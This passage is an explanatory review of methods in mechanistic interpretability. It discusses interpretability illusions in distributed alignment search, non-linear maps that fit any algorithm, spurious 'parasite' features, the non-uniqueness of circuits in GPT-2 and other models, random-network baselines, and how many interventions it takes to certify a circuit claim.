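The layer's contribution moves from 0 to −1. Other patches from the same source give different results.

| What the researcher patches | New state | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 0 |
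| The disconnected direction, u | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The dormant direction, w | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal (1, 1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |
| The other diagonal (1, −1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| The whole state | (−1, 0) | 0 |

The patched coordinate meets the matching condition because −1/√2 is its value on the source prompt. The coordinate orthogonal to it also has a natural value, which it keeps from the base prompt. But the state as a whole fails the condition, because w is −1 in the patched state and never −1 on any prompt. A researcher who checked only the coordinate under test would miss the failure.

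The equal mixture also has the largest effect. If v makes an angle α with the disconnected direction, the contribution changes by −2 cos α sin α, which is largest in magnitude at 45 degrees. Training that rewards a change in the output will therefore tend to find this mixture unless another direction has a larger effect.

### The illusion in GPT-2

To see whether this happens in a real model, Makelov and colleagues studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They looked for the signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers about the repeated name's position. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. It has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on anything later in the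 model.

They trained one direction in this MLP layer and another in the residual stream just after it, then tested both on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording. The table shows how much the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell, and how often the model switched to the wrong name. A fall of 100% would make the two names equally likely.

| What the researcher patches | Fall in logit difference | Switched to the wrong name |
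|---|---|---|
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction behaves like the diagonal in the small example. It loses most of its effect without the disconnected part, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. Using 100 dimensions instead of one didn't solve the problem. The effect was 62%, but it fell to 17% when the researchers patched the disconnected and connected parts separately.

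The residual-stream direction passes the same checks. Every part of the residual stream is connected to some later component, so "disconnected" here means only that a part doesn't affect the name movers' queries. The direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Among the attention heads, only the S-inhibition heads write different values to it depending on which name comes first. DAS can therefore find a real part of the mechanism, but a researcher can't tell from the accuracy score alone whether it has.

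In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues generated random weights for an MLP layer, trained a direction on its activations, and added the effect of the patch to the real layer's output. Patching along this direction lowered the logit difference even more than patching along the original one. Random weights can't have learned anything about indirect objects, so the effect seems to depend on the layer's position between the two groups of heads. Makelov and colleagues expect similar directions in any MLP layer between two components that pass information through the residual stream. The layer's input already carries the signal, so some direction in its activations will correlate with it. The layer's output matrix can produce almost any output, so some other direction will produce a similar signal.

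Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts. In GPT-2 XL, patching along a learned direction in an MLP layer could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction. Earlier work had found that changing an MLP layer's weights can edit a fact even where the model doesn't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention on one direction, so it can succeed by activating a dormant route.

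### The reply

Several researchers who developed DAS reject the word "illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that a real representation will often have a disconnected part too. Earlier layers determine the directions in which activations vary with the input, and later layers use only some of that variation. They therefore see losing some of the effect when the disconnected part is removed as an ordinary result of network geometry.

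Wu and colleagues' main example is a toy network from the original paper, with hidden state (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Everyone agrees that h₃ carries the signal. But when they remove the disconnected part of the h₃ direction and patch from x = 5 into x = 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject the correct component.

This calculation isn't quite right, because what remains of the direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2), must be rescaled to length 1 before patching in Makelov and colleagues' procedure. After rescaling, the patch gives an output of exactly 5. The toy network still doesn't show that the test is reliable, because its output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1). What remains of the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 points the same way, so the misleading direction also passes.

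The objections to the experiments are stronger. A switch rate of 4% is very low for a model that gets over 90% of these sentences right, and Wu and colleagues interpret it as a failure to find anything. In their own runs, the residual stream reached 70% and the MLP layer 4%. They also warn that a percentage fall in logit difference can exaggerate small effects. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by half but the answer stays the same. They further object that each direction in the factual experiment was trained on a single pair of facts. Such a direction can be said to implement only the algorithm "return the source's answer", and there is no reason to expect it to work on other facts.

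The last point seems right, and it limits what the factual experiment can show. The argument from the 4% is weaker. Makelov and colleagues had already pointed out that several components usually share a signal, so one can matter a lot without changing the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues' own results support this. When they trained a direction on each attention head in layer 8 separately, every head scored 0%, including heads 6 and 10, both S-inhibition heads. A score near zero for one component therefore doesn't mean a patch there has no effect.

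Another interpretation of the MLP result is that the layer contains two working parts that always cancel, since the two diagonals in the small example have opposite effects, −1 and 1. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't exclude this. They think it unlikely because the effect persists when the weights are random, because exact cancellation should be rare, and because this interpretation would make nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components part of the mechanism.

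I think the best evidence is the whole-layer patch, which doesn't depend on any definition of "disconnected". When the entire layer is given its values from the source prompt, the model's output doesn't move towards the source's answer. This means the layer as a whole doesn't help carry the position signal in normal operation, so the learned direction fails the stricter reading of causal betweenness, which requires some actual effect to travel the whole route. Wu and colleagues are still right that a large disconnected part isn't enough to reject a direction.

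### Maps without limits

A rotation is a modest way to redescribe a layer. The theorem that Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss concerns reversible maps of any kind, including curved ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that some such map gives perfect interchange intervention accuracy for any network and any algorithm for the same task, provided that five assumptions hold:

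- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always give different activations.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables a place and leave at least one neuron per layer unused.
- The network solves the task.

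The argument depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Because every input produces a unique activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input and write the value of the algorithm's variable into one coordinate. After the swap, the reverse map can send the result to any activation that produces the required answer. The map then does the computation, and the network only has to give each input a distinct activation.

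Sutter and colleagues trained such maps using reversible neural networks. On the equality task, rotations worked well in the early layers of a small trained network but much worse in the third. The flexible maps achieved nearly perfect accuracy in every layer. Even in a network with random weights, the most flexible map scored over 80%.

They also studied indirect object identification in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's variable was whether the repeated name comes first or second. The flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover untrained models, which violate its last assumption because they can't do the task. The two smallest models never learn the task, and the maps were less accurate on them after training than when their weights were random. The largest model begins to learn the task at around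 step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start of training. Accuracy with rotations rose roughly as the model got better at the task.

That last result seems to favour rotations, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring them. Some studies find that networks encode certain features non-linearly, and a rotation might miss these. A more flexible map might find them, but it might also produce features that the network doesn't encode. Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a complex probe can learn a property itself, and they never settled it. Geiger, Harding and Icard respond to the theorem by arguing that a good explanation should also generalise to new cases, a requirement that doesn't depend on the type of map.

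### The benchmark's causal-variable track

The second track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests how well methods can locate a given variable. Each entry specifies a place in the model and a map from activations to features. The benchmark then changes the feature and checks whether the model's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. Mueller and colleagues found that DAS did best. Sparse autoencoder features, which are learned from activations without a target variable, did no better than individual neurons.

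DAS has an advantage here because it trains on the kind of intervention the benchmark scores. Arad and colleagues report that methods with non-linear components brought substantial further improvements in the 2025 shared task. Sutter and colleagues' theorem makes these gains hard to interpret, because the non-linear maps may have found variables that rotations miss, or they may be supplying part of the computation themselves.

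The benchmark's variable for carrying the one in two-digit addition has become a test case for this worry. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, which needs no carry, a successful patch should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1 8B gets over 99% of such problems right, yet rotations could not locate the variable.

### Linear maps can mislead too

A slightly more flexible map does locate it, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that the result is spurious. Their map applies a rotation and then an arbitrary reversible linear map to two of the coordinates.

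This small change matters a great deal. A rotation has to measure the difference between the runs along the same direction in which it then moves the activation. A general linear map can measure along one direction, a, and move along another, b:

h′ = h_b + (a·h_s − a·h_b)b

The vectors a and b need only satisfy a·b = 1. In the earlier example with the state (u, w), a rotation could lower the contribution by at most 1. With a = (1, 0.2) and b = (0, 5), the difference along a is −2, the new state is (1, −10), and the contribution falls by 10. A linear map can therefore make a dormant route strong enough to pass the researcher's test.

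The paper proves that such a map exists under three conditions. Some direction must separate the prompts that have a feature from those that don't, and another direction must control the output. The prompts within each group must also lie close enough together along the first direction that amplifying their differences doesn't change the output by accident. The theorem does not require the model to connect the two directions. A stricter version of the theorem covers rotations.

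To show the problem in a real model, the researchers made up a rule that no English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". Pythia-1B doesn't follow the rule either. Yet the researchers trained a map that made the verb's number depend on the subject's gender, and the map had a strong effect on sentences it was not trained on. Rotations had a weaker effect.

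The carry variable is harder to judge because a model could plausibly use one. Sutter and colleagues give three pieces of evidence against the one they found:

- Deleting the learned plane lowered Llama's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at about 99.1%.
- The same kind of map could use the carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no method of addition needs.
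- When they moved the activation to every part of the learned plane, the two groups of prompts differed along one diagonal and the answer changed along the other.

In the last test for ordinary subject–verb agreement, each group of prompts already lay in the region that produces its own verb. The first piece of evidence is the weakest, since other components can compensate for a deletion. Llama may still have a carry variable, but this map probably didn't find it.

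The paper treats Makelov and colleagues' illusion as a special case. In the more general case, the direction that tracks the input need not be disconnected, since the model may use it for something else, and the direction that controls the output may be active on other prompts. This improves the debate by shifting its focus from whether a direction has a disconnected part to the more important question of whether the model itself links what the direction detects to what it changes.

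### Controls for learned interventions

Testing on new inputs is the most obvious safeguard, and it does catch memorisation. In the 2025 study, the flexible maps for indirect objects did well on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names that had not appeared in training, so new sentences alone would not have exposed the problem. Makelov and colleagues found that directions trained with only two names also did much worse on a wider set. But a spurious link between two directions can also hold on new inputs. Makelov and colleagues' misleading MLP direction worked on new names and new templates, and the map for the made-up agreement rule worked on new sentences.

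Repeating the search on an untrained network shows how much of the score the map can produce by itself. This control showed that flexible maps could score well without a trained network. It is less suited to the problem in *Parasite Features*, because a trained model contains directions that control verbs and sums, and an untrained one probably doesn't. Randomising a single layer, as Makelov and colleagues did, keeps the rest of the model's abilities and tests whether that layer's weights matter.

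Limiting the map reduces the opportunities for a spurious match but risks missing real variables. For the carry variable, rotations failed, but the small extra freedom of a two-dimensional linear adjustment was enough to succeed. Rotations can also mislead, as one did in producing the misleading MLP direction. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where no earlier component can send a signal past the patch at that position. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) assumes a correct alignment and works out which changes of representation preserve it, so its results cannot be used to check whether the first alignment was spurious.

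Checking the whole state addresses the illusion most directly. The simplest check is to patch the entire component from the same source. In GPT-2, this separated the MLP direction from the residual-stream one. It works best when the two prompts differ only in the variable under test, because the patch also carries over any other differences. A researcher can also check whether the patched state resembles natural ones. This check is weaker because Liu and Chen found that distance from natural activations was a poor predictor of misleading successes, and a spurious patch may produce a state that the model reaches naturally on other inputs.

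*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), which studies how language models keep track of separate "mental spaces" in a text, combines several controls. It cites the 2025 theorem and restricts its map to a linear subspace. It reports only the margin by which the learned subspace outperforms a random subspace and a patch that doesn't use the proposed mechanism. It also tests predictions that were not part of the training objective, including a double dissociation between two uses of the information and transfer from one type of space to another.

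A random subspace is a weak baseline because it hasn't been trained to change the answer. A fairer comparison would train the same kind of map, at the same place in the same model, on a rule we know the model doesn't follow. If such a map can make the model choose "are" for "woman" nearly as reliably as for "keys", the score for "keys" is poor evidence that the model uses the direction found for it.

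## Whether passing the tests singles out one circuit

A learned direction can pass an interchange test without belonging to the mechanism. Even when a circuit passes and all its parts work, a different circuit might have passed too. This is a problem because Craver wanted the original criterion to draw a boundary around the mechanism. In *Explaining the Brain*, he says that a good constitutive explanation names all and only the components relevant to the phenomenon.

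### Confirming parts and excluding them

Baumgartner and Casini argue that the 2021 revision gives up this aim. A component that meets all four conditions belongs to the mechanism, but one that fails any of them may or may not belong. The status of blood flow in the brain, which Craver excluded in 2007, would remain undecided. They also mention the debate over whether things outside the body, such as a wearable holographic device, can be part of someone's thinking. The revised criterion could admit the device but never rule it out, so it favours those who think such things can be.

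Craver and colleagues answer that they offered the conditions only as sufficient evidence, because some parts, such as kidneys and bicycle brackets, fail them. That explains why the criterion excludes nothing, but it leaves no test for whether a set of components includes "all and only" those in the mechanism.

Baumgartner and Casini prefer their own theory, which gives necessary and sufficient conditions. A set of parts makes up a phenomenon if every cause of the phenomenon directly affects at least one member of the set. This must remain true however many more causes researchers discover, and the set must contain no redundant members. A part is relevant if it belongs to some such set. Both kidneys are therefore relevant, though perhaps in different sets, and the bicycle bracket is not. Even under this theory, researchers can exclude a part only provisionally, after a long search has failed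 to find a set that contains it.

Circuit research usually excludes components on less evidence than either version of Craver's criterion requires. ACDC, for example, drops a connection when corrupting it barely changes the output, so a single failed inhibition experiment is enough to exclude it. Craver's 2007 rule would require the top-down experiment to fail as well. ACDC's approach is reasonable if the goal is a small subgraph that reproduces the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the discarded components play no role.

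### Two circuits that both work

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Two components, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. To test a proposed circuit, a researcher sets everything outside it to 0. The table compares each circuit's predicted outputs with those of the full network.

| Proposed circuit | Input 1 | Input 0, A set to 1 | Input 0, B set to 1 |
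|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A faithfulness test uses only the first column of results and the unaltered run on input 0, where every output is 0. Three of the four circuits pass. Preferring small circuits still leaves two, and no rule that treats A and B alike can choose between those two. Setting A or B to 1 while the input is 0, which amounts to a restoring patch, rules out every circuit except the one that contains both A and B.

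Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence could determine it uniquely. Faithfulness alone doesn't identify the circuit here, but adding two interventions does. Adding interventions can never increase the number of explanations that fit perfectly. In a large network, though, researchers don't know in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidate explanations.

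### An exhaustive search

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues counted how many explanations pass the field's usual tests. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They first searched for circuits by running every possible subgraph as a network of its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates that fit the observed activations, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

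They then worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. One candidate computes "A or B" and "not both", and checks whether both hold. The other computes "A without B" and "B without A", and checks whether either holds. Interchange intervention accuracy was 100% for 159 alignments, including some for each algorithm.

The first two counts probably exaggerate the problem. A circuit didn't have to be minimal to count, so the 85 circuits should include the whole network, which contains all the others. Some of the readings also differ very little. In another XOR network, two first-layer neurons compute "not both" and "neither", and a neuron in the next layer takes them as input. That neuron could be computing whether either of them is on, or just copying "not both". The two readings disagree only when "not both" is off and "neither" is on, which no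 input can produce. A researcher could create that combination by patching, but it is the kind of unnatural combination that the matching condition is meant to guard against.

The two algorithms are harder to dismiss, because they posit different intermediate steps and both passed a test based on interventions.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one reading. Training a network to compute up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

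They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. They couldn't search the earlier layers, but any working circuit there could be joined to each of the 3,209.

### Accepting several explanations or demanding more

One response is to accept several explanations, as long as each predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues compare this with physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

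The other response is to demand stricter criteria. In their experiments, choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They see more promise in the full definition of causal abstraction, which would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for anything it leaves out. They also suggest testing explanations against several independent criteria.

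The existence of several sufficient circuits need not prevent us from identifying which components belong to a mechanism. In the example with A and B, both components lie causally between input and output, so both are parts, and the two smaller circuits are incomplete lists of the same mechanism's parts. Two incompatible algorithms are a more serious problem because they can't be combined into one mechanism.

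### Different circuits in language models

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) exhaustively searched small groups of neurons, which nobody can do for a whole language model. Yavuz asked three models with one to two billion parameters two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons, copied in their values from a question about the intermediate step, and tested all 4,096 subsets.

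Patching all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, patching either of two non-overlapping subsets was enough. This was true of 13 of the 15 cases where the model had favoured the right answer by less than 4 logits, but only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results. When a model only narrowly prefers "Scar", many small changes can switch its answer, so each subset may be only part of the mechanism.

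Whole circuits vary too. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that using different examples of the same concept can produce a substantially different circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues think such differences are often superficial. They extracted their 75 circuits using tokens that were common or rare in the training data. The circuits differed, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They conclude that the search samples from a set of interchangeable subgraphs. As a check, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the same methods detected that difference.

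*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) disputes that circuits are interchangeable. Mahale searched for GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections. Their functional agreement was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The most common result placed the mechanism mainly in the early layers, and the second most common in the late ones.

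Circuit size accounts for much of this. Some circuits had 10 connections and others had 10,000, and two circuits of those sizes can share at most 0.1% of their combined connections. But even among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs differed in which layers mattered most, compared with 38% for random circuits.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the inputs but not the method, whereas Mahale also varied the method, including the measure of success. Circuits found by the same method may be interchangeable even if circuits found by different methods are not.

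Researchers may also be able to compare two models' mechanisms without choosing a single description of either. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm intact. They test whether a model's internal representations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. The score is 1 if there is no difference and 0 if the model's own variants are always closer. On the task of identifying indirect objects, the average score was at least 0.73 within each of the GPT-2 and Pythia families and 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. However, researchers need a circuit to determine which components they can safely alter, so an incomplete circuit could make the results misleading.

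### Explanations of random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The flexible maps that succeeded on untrained language models are one example. The title refers to a 2009 experiment with a similar problem, in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested.

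It proposes a statistical test that applies to any method. The researcher chooses a score for the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness. The researcher then repeats the entire analysis on B networks with the same architecture and random weights, and calculates:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) ÷ (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none match, 20 random networks are enough to bring p below 0.05.

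The paper tries this on probes, with 100 random networks per task. Probes on every layer of BERT distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the token vectors and survives random processing, so the test measures what training added.

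Researchers can randomise only part of the network, such as one block of layers, and each choice tests a different claim. Comparing the selected neurons with random neurons in the same trained model is a weaker test. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero while the model answered questions about capital cities. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from other questions also did almost nothing, because they hardly varied between questions. The model appeared to need these nearly constant values, but the neurons showed no sign of carrying information about a particular city.

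Beating random networks still doesn't make an explanation unique. In the example with A and B, a circuit containing only A would beat the random networks as easily as one containing only B.

### Assumptions that papers leave out

A test result supports a causal conclusion only under certain assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list three for activation patching: the named components account for every causal route, the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel route, and the chosen measure captures the behaviour of interest. They argue that papers often report a validation score, such as faithfulness, as causal evidence without stating the assumptions this requires.

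One coder first examined ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions. Five treated a validation score as causal support without stating the assumptions, and three partly did so. Two coders then examined 30 papers and again found no such section. They classified 19 papers as substituting validation for identification when disagreements were resolved in the papers' favour, and 26 when disagreements were resolved against them.

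These figures are rough. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and warn that the exact counts depend on the coding rules. The coders agreed moderately on substitution (a kappa of 0.43) and poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (0.26). They also worked from abstracts and basic publication details, so they could easily have missed a section in the main text. The smaller audit used the main texts, but it classified Wang and colleagues' indirect-object study as having no test that could falsify its assumptions. That seems too harsh, because the study tested whether the circuit was complete and found that it left something out.

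Lin and Liu recommend that any paper making a causal claim list its assumptions, test or stress at least one, and explain how its conclusions would change if an assumption failed. This recommendation doesn't depend on the counts.

### The cost of certifying a claim

He and colleagues ask how many interventions it takes to establish a claim about a circuit. A set of attention heads suffices if its success rate, the share of prompt pairs in which patching it makes the model prefer the source's answer, is above a threshold such as 90%. Since researchers can test only some of the prompts, they need a rule for when to stop and assert the claim. For a rule that is sure to assert a true claim eventually:

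average number of interventions ≥ ln(1/α) ÷ D

Here α is the accepted risk of asserting a false claim, and D is the average information one intervention gives for distinguishing the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. If α is 5% and the researcher is testing one set against the 90% threshold, the minimum is about 180 interventions when the set's true success rate is 95% and about 5,200 when it is 91%. The minimum grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance between the true rate and the threshold.

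The usual practice of estimating a success rate and comparing it with the threshold is riskier. When the best set was half a percentage point below the threshold, testing on 100 prompts led to the wrong conclusion that some set met it 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, the error rate was still 16%.

The number of interventions needed also depends on the form of the claim. Showing that "some set of at most three heads suffices" requires finding only one set that works, however many others exist. Showing that "no smaller set suffices" requires evidence against each head alone and every pair. He and colleagues tested both kinds of claim on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. They certified 220 of 223 claims that some small set suffices, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. Ruling out each head alone in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling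 out every pair took between 100,000 and 300,000.

Where both claims succeeded, they certified the exact size of the smallest sufficient set. For recalling a country's capital, that set contained two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and three in each of the models from the same family with 0.5 and 3 billion, although all three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

More than one set of the certified smallest size may work, but sometimes only one does. In five versions of GPT-2 small trained from different random seeds, exactly one pair of heads was sufficient for identifying indirect objects at the 90% threshold. A larger set that includes neither head might also work. A smallest sufficient set can also omit parts of the mechanism, because it can leave out heads that do the same job as those it includes.

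The revised criterion therefore provides no test for ruling a component out, because ruling one out takes much more evidence than confirming one. Under Wang and colleagues' minimality rule, for example, a researcher can confirm that a head belongs to their 26-head circuit by finding one set of other heads whose removal makes that head matter. To exclude the head, the researcher would have to check all 2²⁵ sets, or about 34 million.
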